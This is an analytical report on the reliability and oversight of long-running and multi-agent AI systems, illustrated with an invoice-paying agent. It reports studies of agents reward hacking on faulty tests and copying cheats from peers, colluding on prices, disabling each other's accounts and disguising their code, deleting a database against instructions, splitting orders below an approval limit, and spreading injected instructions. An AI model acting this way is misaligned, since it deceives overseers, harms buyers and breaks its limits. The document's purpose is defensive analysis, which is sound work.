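An early mistake can make later ones more likely, because the scaffolding sends the record of earlier steps back to the model on every turn. If the agent wrongly notes that a supplier offers a 10% discount, it may underpay every later invoice from that supplier. Under the formula, a task fails at the first unrepaired error, so later errors add to the clean-up but don't change the 37%. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), filed with NIST in March, lists error compounding over extended sessions among the problems that need research, since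 current evaluations score individual tasks.

### Experiments on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). This "time horizon" was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had guessed the human times for many of them.

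The tasks that AI models can finish have since grown longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months, though no model met METR's standard on work that depends on judgement. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

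A 50% success rate is reasonable for tracking progress but too low for tasks such as paying suppliers, and an agent's time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post from August 2025, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

Those two figures also allow a rough test of the formula. If errors came at a constant rate per minute of work, a model with an 80% success rate at 25 minutes would fall to 50% at about 78 minutes. GPT-5 fell to 50% at 137 minutes, so its success rate declined more slowly with task length than the formula predicts.

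Data from real work show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how the company's coding agents perform on its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
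|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The success rate on longer tasks should therefore have been about 0.46², or 21%, in October and about 5% in March. Both results were well above that. Some tasks are probably hard for agents at any length and others easy at any length, as in the example with two kinds of task. Researchers may also be more careful about which long tasks they give agents.

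The type of work mattered more than the length of the task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An average across all tasks would mislead a company that used agents for only one of these types of work.

Benchmark results can also differ greatly from results at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier. Part of it may come from the conversion between measures or from different definitions of success, but it is too large for the manufacturer to treat a published horizon as a forecast for its invoices. The manufacturer needs to test the agent on its own invoices.

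### Repeating the same task

One successful test is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that need web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and changes to bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

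Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues scored each task's consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the scores over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it. Four successes in five attempts score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04.

Consistency was low across all the models, including the newest. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, so a better scaffold might give more consistent results. Readers found a mistake in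 an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so anyone quoting the early figures should check them against the later version.

The τ-bench results are the most relevant to accounts payable. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, though the newest models had far fewer violations overall. Another AI model judged the violations, which adds some error.

Princeton University's filing, which draws on an earlier stage of the same research with 14 models, gives the example of an agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical cases. The researchers argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because a company can keep it away from those tasks. This is right for actions such as refunds, but random failure has an advantage in steps that only read or compare, because repeating the step can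 expose the error. If an agent reads an invoice total correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three readings is right about 97% of the time. Repeating the reading doesn't improve accuracy if the agent always misreads the same invoices.

The filing also suggests that agents acting alone in critical infrastructure, or where public safety is at stake, will need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. No agent was close in March. Even at 99.9%, an agent doing a 100-step task could leave only one error unrepaired in about 100,000 steps. If a check repaired 90% of errors, the agent could make one error in about 10,000 steps. This reliability would also be hard to prove, because an agent would have to complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure for a company to be 95% confident that it met the 99.9% standard. An invoice agent doesn't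 need to be this reliable if most of its mistakes are small and correctable.

### Acceptable steps that add up to an unacceptable result

The formula counts a task as a success if every step is right, but some tasks fail even then. Koch writes that an agent "may look harmless at each individual step" while its actions together form a course that nobody would accept.

Koch's main example is an agent that buys supplies under a rule that any purchase above €5,000 needs human approval. Koch rates this rule as highly suitable for automatic enforcement, since software can check the amount before the order goes out. But an agent that needs €12,000 of parts could place three €4,000 orders with the same vendor. Each order would be below the limit, for something the company needs, at a fair price and from an approved vendor, yet the company would have spent €12,000 without the human approval the rule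 was meant to require. The agent may not have intended to avoid the rule, and may just have ordered parts as each request arrived.

A test of single outputs would miss this, because it gives the agent one request and compares the resulting order with the right answer. All three orders would pass. The fault is in their total, which doesn't appear in any of the test cases, so adding thousands more single cases wouldn't help.

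To find an error that compounds over many steps, a tester has to run the whole task in a copy of the company's systems and examine the full record of actions as well as the final state. The tester can then check how much the agent paid each vendor, what data left the company, and whether any approval came after the action it was meant to authorise. Rabanser and colleagues analysed complete interactions in this way to look for violations on τ-bench.

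Software can enforce some of these limits while the agent works. A running 30-day total for each vendor would stop the second order, which would bring the total to €8,000. Koch therefore wants controls judged partly on whether they account for earlier steps, work passed to sub-agents and accumulated state.

Other properties of a run are much harder to turn into a rule. Koch considers the requirement to keep supplier rankings fair poorly suited to automatic enforcement and leaves it to design, audits and human review. When the accounts-payable agent keeps querying small suppliers' invoices, a missing date or reference may justify each query. Only a comparison across hundreds of invoices would show that small suppliers wait three weeks longer to be paid.

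### What the proposed controls would change

The Berkeley profile and the comments to NIST include several controls for long tasks. In terms of the formula, they do quite different things.

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Testing under degraded conditions | Raises p, if the company fixes the faults it finds |
| Comparing results with people's and with past results | Changes neither p nor c, but can show that one of them has fallen |
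| Validating plans before execution | Raises c for errors that are visible in the plan |
| Preferring reversible actions, and rollback | Raise c if the error comes to light during the task, and limit damage if it comes to light later |
| Splitting tasks | Limits damage, and raises c only with a check between the parts |

PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile recommends testing agents during partial system failures, with limited resources, under deadlines and when the environment suddenly changes. The Princeton experiments by Rabanser and colleagues suggest adding reworded instructions to this list. When the team made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, most models did nearly as well as without the faults. Changing data formats also had little effect, but many models did noticeably worse when the team only reworded the instructions. A manufacturer that tests its agent only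 with a broken database connection may be testing what the agent already does well, so it should also send the same invoice request in five different wordings.

Berkeley's profile recommends comparing an agent's performance with people's and with its own earlier performance. The human comparison keeps expectations reasonable, because clerks also pay wrong invoices. But an agent can pose a greater risk than a clerk with the same error rate. A clerk who misreads one unusual invoice may read the next one correctly, while an agent could repeat the error on every invoice with that layout before anyone notices.

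Comparing test results with past ones is most useful after an update. Princeton University warns that a newer model is not always more reliable and recommends repeating the tests at regular intervals. Small test sets can mislead, however. If the old version made five errors on 500 invoices and the new one makes ten, the difference could easily be chance.

PPC Land says the Berkeley profile also recommends validating an agent's plan before execution, mainly to keep anyone from manipulating the agent's goals. This would work much like the dry run that Stanford Law School's commentary proposes. Because the checking software has the whole list of planned tool calls, it can reject combinations, such as three orders to one vendor that together exceed the approval limit, before any money moves. A review afterwards can't do that.

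The validator should enforce the order of steps only where it matters, such as matching an invoice before scheduling its payment, rather than require a fixed script. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar types of action from one run to the next but varied the order, so a fixed script would reject many good plans.

Plan validation can't catch errors that happen later. An agent may have a good plan to look up an order and then misread the order number. If 30% of the agent's errors are in its plans and the validator catches and corrects 90% of those, c is only 0.27, and the 99% agent completes about 48% of its 100-step tasks. The agent may also change its plan halfway through, and the software then has to validate the new plan because the original approval doesn't cover it.

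**Reversible actions and rollback.** To correct an error, the company must detect it and then undo it. If a check detects a share d of errors and the company can undo a share r of those, the share corrected is c = d × r. If a check detects 90% of errors and half of those can be undone, c is 0.45. The 99% agent then completes about 58% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 90% if every detected error could be undone.

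The simplest way to raise r is to choose actions that are easy to reverse. The accounts-payable agent can schedule a payment for Friday instead of sending it at once, archive a supplier's record instead of deleting it, and draft an email instead of sending it. Delaying a payment does little harm if the invoice isn't due, and it leaves several days to find a mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance's tool inventory has an entry for reversibility that would help a company find such substitutes.

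Broad risk categories are a poor guide to which errors can be undone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) sorts uses of agents into four risk tiers and puts managing financial accounts in the second, for harm that is significant but recoverable. That description fits a wrong ledger entry but not $40,000 that has already gone to a fraudster.

Rollback restores an earlier state after an error. The software saves the old value before each change, so it can later restore, for example, a supplier's previous bank details. Wallsten and Oh Lam list monitoring with rollback among the most frequent requests in the comments to NIST. Elastic proposed isolating a suspicious agent and reversing its changes before the problem spreads. Princeton University considers rollback especially important where no person checks an action before it takes effect. PPC Land's account of the Berkeley profile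 mentions rollback only as something an agent might undermine. That risk is a good reason to keep the saved values where the agent can't alter them.

Restoring a whole database is a crude form of rollback. If the agent makes an error at midnight and the manager restores the midnight copy at eight in the morning, eight hours of correct work are also lost. Undoing only the bad change is better, but the software then has to find everything that depended on it. If the agent used a wrong discount for 30 invoices, correcting the discount doesn't correct the 30 payments. Rollback also can't restore data that nobody saved. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

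Berkeley's profile recommends dividing complex tasks so that one compromised agent can do less harm. However, dividing a task doesn't make it more likely to succeed. If each step has a chance p of succeeding, two halves of 50 steps have a combined chance of p⁵⁰ × p⁵⁰ = p¹⁰⁰, the same as the undivided task. Dividing the task may even lower the chance if details get lost when one agent hands work to another.

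Splitting a task works much better with a check at the end of each part. Suppose the company divides a 100-step task into ten parts of ten steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. It then completes each part correctly about 90% of the time. If a check catches 90% of the failed parts and the agent gets one more try at each part caught, the whole task succeeds about 84% of the time, compared with 37% without checks. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first and that the company can undo the failed part before the agent starts again. For invoices, the check fits best just before the payment leaves, because everything up to that point can still be undone.

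## Risks that arise when agents interact

A check just before payment is only as reliable as the information it uses, and much of the manufacturer's information comes from other agents, such as the sub-agent's match reports and the invoices that a supplier's own agent may write. Suppose the manufacturer tests its main agent on a thousand invoices, all with accurate match reports, and finds no wrong payments. The manufacturer still doesn't know what the agent would do with a false report, because the test didn't include any.

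An agent that is safe alone can be unsafe in a group because its actions depend on what it reads, and other agents change what it reads. The harm can arise in several ways, and a control that stops one may not stop the others.

### False information that other agents reuse

Suppose the sub-agent misreads an order for 100 valves as 1,000 and reports that an invoice for 1,000 matches it. The main agent pays the invoice, and a stock-planning agent then reads the payment record and rents extra storage. Only the sub-agent made a mistake, but two other agents acted on it.

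Agents vary in how well they notice unreliable reports. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of its Mythos 5 model stayed near 85%.

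The arrangement of the agents also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. It used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and kept the tools and computing budgets the same.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 1.0 | 46.6% |
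| Independent | Nobody, and an aggregator joins the results unchecked | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinating agent with each of the others | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinating agent with the others, and some of them directly | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the text in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is not a ratio of failed tasks, which was about 1.2, since independent groups failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. The independent agents never exchanged messages, so the figure can't be evidence of errors passing from one to another. Once the analysis included other measures, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

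The effect of using a group of agents instead of a single agent depended heavily on the type of task. On financial analysis, groups with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because the agents could research different parts of a question in parallel. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, groups of agents working independently lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%.

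A central agent seems to help only if it checks what it receives. In the centralised groups, the central agent cross-checked the others' work before combining it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which modelled how a single error spreads through a group, found that errors spread rapidly where agents communicated through a hub. The two results are compatible, since a hub that relays messages without checking them can send one error to every other agent. The manufacturer's main agent is such a hub if it accepts every match report.

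### Malicious instructions that spread

A malicious instruction can spread further than a false report if it also tells each agent to pass it on. For example, a hidden line in an invoice could tell the sub-agent to copy the line into its match report. The main agent would read it there and might copy it into emails to other suppliers' agents. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile compares such prompts to computer worms and, because they can adapt, to viruses that change form.

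*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that ideas and goals can spread among cooperating agents and persist in their memory files. Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones, and ideas of both kinds spread less when they had to pass through an intermediate agent. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them nearly immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems a fair reading of their results. The manufacturer should add the warning because doing so takes almost no effort, but it works only if the model follows it.

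### Conflicting goals

Agents can also harm each other's work when nobody has attacked them and all their information is correct. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents began to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

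The researchers ran 120 of these episodes per model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability didn't reliably prevent the fighting.

The manufacturer could easily set up a milder version by telling one agent to take every early-payment discount and another to keep as much cash in the bank as possible. Each may keep undoing the other's payment schedule, even though both would pass if tested separately.

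### Collusion

Selling agents collude when they keep prices high together instead of competing, which makes buyers pay more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Two similar agents with long time horizons settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to cooperate.

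Differences between the sellers often kept prices closer to the competitive level. Prices were only 10% above that level when one agent mainly pursued immediate profit, and 7% above when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Five sellers raised prices by 3%. But three sellers raised them by 36%, and pairing a larger model with a smaller one still raised them by 21%, so variety among agents is not a dependable safeguard.

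Direct messages made it easier for agents to agree on prices in Anthropic's pricing game. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

### Bad habits copied from peers

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test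 pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The word "accepted" accounted for much of the cheating. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any teammate's work. In a matching group of team agents with an empty file and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Marking the same cheat as rejected made agents less likely to copy it, but most still did. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. One plausible reason most agents still copied the cheat is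 that the file also gave them a method that passed, when every honest program had failed.

Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheater was planted to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

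These experiments probably overstate the danger for ordinary work, because honest agents could never pass. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the networks.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. The researchers trained small open models until they cheated on programming tests, then showed the resulting code to 14 other models. After seeing ten examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 85% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed its first attempt and could retry with the test results, it cheated in about a quarter of those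 cases. A buyer should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, including on second attempts, rather than rely on the maker's name.

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for cheating to spread. Suppose a small share x of the passing work in circulation consists of cheats, and each agent sees k examples. Let a be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and u its chance of passing when it sees none. About kx of the agents see a cheat, so new cheats appear at a rate of about kxa, compared with u for other passing work. The next share of cheats is then about

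x × (k × a / u).

Cheating grows if ka/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, where k is the number of examples, a is the chance of copying, and u is the share of tasks the agent passes without cheating. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is 0.63 for an agent that passes 80% of its tasks without cheating, but 1.67 for one that passes 30%. Cheating should therefore spread most on hard tasks, where there is little honest work to dilute it. An invoice with missing paperwork is a hard task in this sense if the agent can clear it only by inventing an order number.

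### A map of the invoice agents' connections

The Cloud Security Alliance proposes a map showing which agents are connected and where the trust boundaries lie. A trust boundary is a point where information or authority passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The manufacturer's map might look like this (the limits are illustrative).

| Connection | What passes along it | Limit at the boundary |
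|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent to main agent | Invoices and messages | Take account numbers and order details only from the manufacturer's own records |
| Main agent to sub-agent | One invoice and one order | Give read access to those two documents only |
| Sub-agent to main agent | The match report | Allow "match" or a code from a fixed list, with no free text |
| Main agent to supplier's agent | Payment dates and queries | Use templates, and include only that supplier's details |
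| Main agent's memory to its later tasks | Notes on suppliers | Store only confirmed facts, with their source |

The third limit would stop the hidden line described above, because a report made of fixed codes cannot contain it. The report could still be false, so ordinary code should compare the totals.

Trust boundaries should depend on where information came from as well as who owns the agent. The sub-agent reads text from strangers, so its output deserves no more trust than that text. The manufacturer could easily mark everything behind the mailbox as trusted because it owns both the main agent and the sub-agent.

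A map that shows only messages would also miss some connections. The agents in Vaid's teams copied cheats from a shared file, and Anthropic's sellers coordinated through public listings, so shared files, databases and memory belong on the map too. The map helps a company decide where to put limits and which combinations of agents to test, though it doesn't block anything by itself.

### Testing the whole group

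The Berkeley profile's comparison of a group of agents with single agents can show where errors come from. Suppose the main agent makes 5 wrong payments per thousand invoices when its match reports are accurate, and the sub-agent's false reports would cause another 10. If the two agents together make 40, the other 25 come from how they interact.

The comparison can also show that the group of agents isn't worth using. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Removing an unnecessary agent also removes every risk that comes from its connections to other agents.

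A group test with well-behaved agents can give false reassurance. Vaid's agents cheated only 4% of the time when their teammates' work was honest, so a company that tested such a team would have missed the problem. The tester has to plant faults, such as a false match report, a hidden instruction or a shortcut marked as accepted. The tester should also examine messages and actions together, because agents may discuss a plan they never carry out, or carry one out without discussing it. *Colosseum* (2026) recommends this approach for detecting agents that collude to pursue a goal other than the one they were given.

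### Limits on information, separate channels and incentives

PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile recommends limiting what agents can share, so that they can't set up covert channels. The evidence partly supports this. Unequal access to price data reduced collusion in the simulated market, and Vaid found that cheating carried over less to a fresh agent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty file.

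Agents that work together need to share information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Strict limits on sharing would probably make such group failures more common.

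Limits on communication between agents can also block warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they could see one cheater and received no warning. One chat message from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. A warning worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The manufacturer should therefore restrict documents and free text between its agents, but give them a quick way to report a fault before any work is accepted.

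The Berkeley profile also recommends keeping agents' traffic separate from other digital traffic, to stop malware and system failures from spreading. This would let the manufacturer cut off its agents without shutting down the staff's email. Separation does little to stop agents from passing false information to each other, since a false report does the same harm on a private channel. In Vaid's teams, for example, the cheating spread through a file made for the agents' own use.

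According to PPC Land, the profile warns that agents rewarded only for beating their peers may learn to sabotage them. This is good advice for developers who train agents to compete, but it would not have prevented the fight over the program, which began with incompatible instructions. A company that deploys agents can do more by comparing their goals before starting them and letting only one agent change each record.

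Companies can also reward cheating without meaning to. Hu and colleagues had coordinating agents assign tasks among four coders, using each coder's record of passed tests. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. If the manufacturer sends more invoices to whichever agent clears them fastest, it may favour the one that skips checks. It should instead judge agents on payments that someone has later confirmed.

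### One agent reviewing another

Many designs rely on one agent to check another's work. This review can keep bad work from being accepted without stopping other agents from copying it. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat then appeared in a shared file, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat themselves.

How much this matters depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks and cheat on 7% of them, or 70. If all of the agents have seen a rejected cheat, the rate might rise to 34%, or 340 cheats. A reviewer that misses 1 cheat in 172 would let through about two of the 340, while one that misses 1 in 10 would let through 34, up from 7. A company that tests its reviewer only on agents that haven't seen a rejected cheat would therefore underestimate how many cheats get past the reviewer.

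Hu and colleagues report results more favourable to reviewers. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, and several blocked all or nearly all when the team could revise rejected work. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the original test. The manufacturer's reviewer should therefore see the invoice and the order, but not the sub-agent's verdict.

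Removing rejected work from the shared file might stop the copying, since agents that saw only honest work rarely cheated, but Vaid leaves this for future research. The company could keep the rejected work in a log that only its staff can read. Vaid also advises marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For invoices, the equivalent is a check against the warehouse's delivery record, which the agent can't edit.

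### When the other agent belongs to another company

Both profiles are written for an organisation managing its own systems. The manufacturer can't inspect the supplier's agent, see its instructions or find out when its model changes. It also can't fix the incentives, because the agent works for the supplier, which gains if the manufacturer overpays.

The manufacturer can still control its own side of the connection. It can refuse any payment that doesn't match an order and a delivery, whatever message the supplier's agent sends. It can test its own system against simulated supplier agents that send errors, deliberate falsehoods or hidden instructions. It can require the supplier by contract to give notice before major changes and to name a person who can stop the agent. With a few hundred suppliers, it would probably negotiate such terms only with the largest, so its own limits have to work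 without the suppliers' cooperation.

The manufacturer should also limit how many messages it accepts from each supplier. Many suppliers may use the same invoicing product, and copies of one model often react to a problem in the same way. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. If the manufacturer paid a day late, hundreds of suppliers' agents could send reminders every few seconds. The limit would keep the mailbox usable in that case, when the agents could overwhelm it together without any one of them malfunctioning badly.

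A manufacturer can do little about collusion between its suppliers. If two valve makers' pricing agents both raise their prices by 20%, each invoice will still match its order and every check will pass. The purchasing department can compare prices over time and ask for more quotes, but higher steel costs would produce the same pattern. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, points out that no single firm's records can show whether agents collude or fail together. A competition authority could demand records from both valve makers. Keppo and colleagues suggest enforcement against data-sharing between competitors as one remedy. A profile can help by having each company keep records of its agents' prices and messages, which an investigator could later compare.

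## Human oversight of long-running tasks

The manufacturer needs someone to notice a bad payment before it goes out on Friday, while a competition authority might read an agent's records months later. The relevant outcome in the AI RMF is Map 3.5, which covers human oversight.

In the Playbook, NIST suggests training the people who oversee a system and distinguishing them from the people who use it. It also suggests evaluating oversight practices "for validity and reliability" and retesting them after extensive changes. NIST considers this evaluation vital before a high-stakes system is deployed. The evaluation is the most useful part of the advice because human oversight is a control that can fail. The manufacturer could plant twenty bad invoices in a test run and count how many its reviewer catches.

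### Speed, volume and expertise

PPC Land reports that Madkour and colleagues expect traditional oversight to become ineffective as agents work faster than people can review, produce more than people can read, and perhaps exceed their overseers' knowledge.

When the accounts-payable agent processes a thousand invoices in eight hours, it schedules a payment about every 29 seconds. At ten steps per invoice, it also logs 10,000 actions, which a manager would need about 28 hours to read at ten seconds each.

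Reviewers may also lack the expertise to check an agent's work. Suppose a contract ties the price of valves to a steel index, and the agent works out that an invoice 8% above the order price is correct. A clerk who can't follow the calculation can only trust it or hold up the payment. Hiring more clerks would help with speed and volume but not with the lack of expertise. The company could instead make the agent's conclusion easier to check, for example by having it attach the contract clause and the published index figure.

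### The Berkeley profile's triggers and layers

According to Stanford Law School's commentary, Madkour and colleagues recommend checkpoints with two kinds of trigger under Map 3.5. Some triggers are based on quantities, such as how long the agent has run unsupervised or how many calls it has made to other programs. Others are based on the kind of request, such as one outside the agent's defined scope.

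The profile divides review among three layers of oversight. At the manufacturer, software could check all thousand invoices against orders and deliveries. A clerk would review the mismatches and any payment to a new account, and refer any suspected fraud by a major supplier to the finance director. PPC Land reports that in lower-stakes settings, supervising or "guardian" agents may monitor other agents in real time as a first line of defence.

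Layered review saves people's attention for the cases that need it, but each reviewer sees only what the layer below passes up. If the software flags 60% of bad invoices and the clerk catches 80% of those, the company stops 48% of all bad invoices, however good its finance director is. Improving the software's rules may therefore stop more bad invoices than adding a review committee.

### Actions between checkpoints

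An agent that takes r actions an hour takes r × t actions between checkpoints t hours apart. The accounts-payable agent takes 1,250 actions an hour, of which 125 schedule a payment.

| Checkpoint | Actions since the last one | Payments scheduled since the last one | Checkpoints in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | 2,500 | 250 | 4 |
| Every 30 minutes | 625 | about 62 | 16 |
| Every 100 calls | 100 | 10 | 100 |

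Triggering human review after a set number of calls is safer than triggering it after a set time. If a new model makes the agent twice as fast, a checkpoint every half hour covers twice as many payments, while one every 100 calls still covers ten. The count has to include calls by sub-agents, or the main agent will reach the threshold later by delegating more. For payments, a limit on the total amount scheduled since the last review would be better, because ten invoices could be worth $1,000 or $400,000.

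The calculation also has to include the reviewer's time. If the agent handles N invoices, the company escalates a share s of them, and a proper review takes m minutes, then the reviewer needs N × s × m / 60 hours. With a thousand invoices and six minutes per review, escalating 1% takes one hour, 5% takes five hours and 20% takes twenty. A company can also start from the time available. If the reviewer has four hours, the company can escalate 4% of these invoices, and it should choose triggers that produce about that many.

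During an overnight run, nobody is there to answer the agent, so if it stops at its first checkpoint at 11 p.m., it will do nothing until morning. An agent processing invoices can avoid this by setting a doubtful invoice aside and continuing with the next one, because most invoices don't depend on each other. That wouldn't work for moving a company's records to a new database, where a doubtful step may affect every step after it.

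### Checkpoints and approval gates

Stanford Law School's commentary argues that checkpoints come too late. An agent may search, call other programs, delegate work and revise its results within a single run, and so make the important decisions before a threshold triggers a review. The commentary calls checkpoints "retrospective" and prefers "prospective" approval gates, which block specified actions until a person authorises them.

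A good objection to time-based triggers is that they can delay the review of a harmful action. With a checkpoint every half hour, a fraudulent payment could be the third of 62 payments, and the reviewer would not see it until 29 minutes later.

The objection is weaker against the profile as a whole. The commentary claims that agents don't work in discrete steps where someone could insert a checkpoint, but the scaffolding runs tool calls that software can inspect one by one. If the accounts-payable agent requests a refund tool outside its scope, the scaffolding can hold the request before it runs, so the trigger works as a gate. PPC Land also reports that the profile recommends mandatory human review for high-risk or anomalous actions and human approval for external communications. These are gates too if the review comes before the action.

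A later review may be enough if the action can still be undone. If an agent schedules payments on Monday night for Friday, a clerk who reviews them on Tuesday can still cancel them, but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. A checkpoint may therefore be enough for the payments, while the emails need a gate that holds them until someone approves them.

US bank examiners use similar terms. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework defines a human "in the loop" as one who approves an action before it happens, and a human "on the loop" as one who actively monitors the system with the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. A finance manager who is asleep while the agent runs has the authority to intervene but lacks the practical ability.

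Requiring human approval for every action would fully address the Stanford objection. But the manufacturer's clerk would then have to handle 10,000 approval requests a month, and evidence suggests that people handle large numbers of approvals poorly.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer approval steps, so its interpretations warrant some caution.

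Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions. The median run lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile run length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

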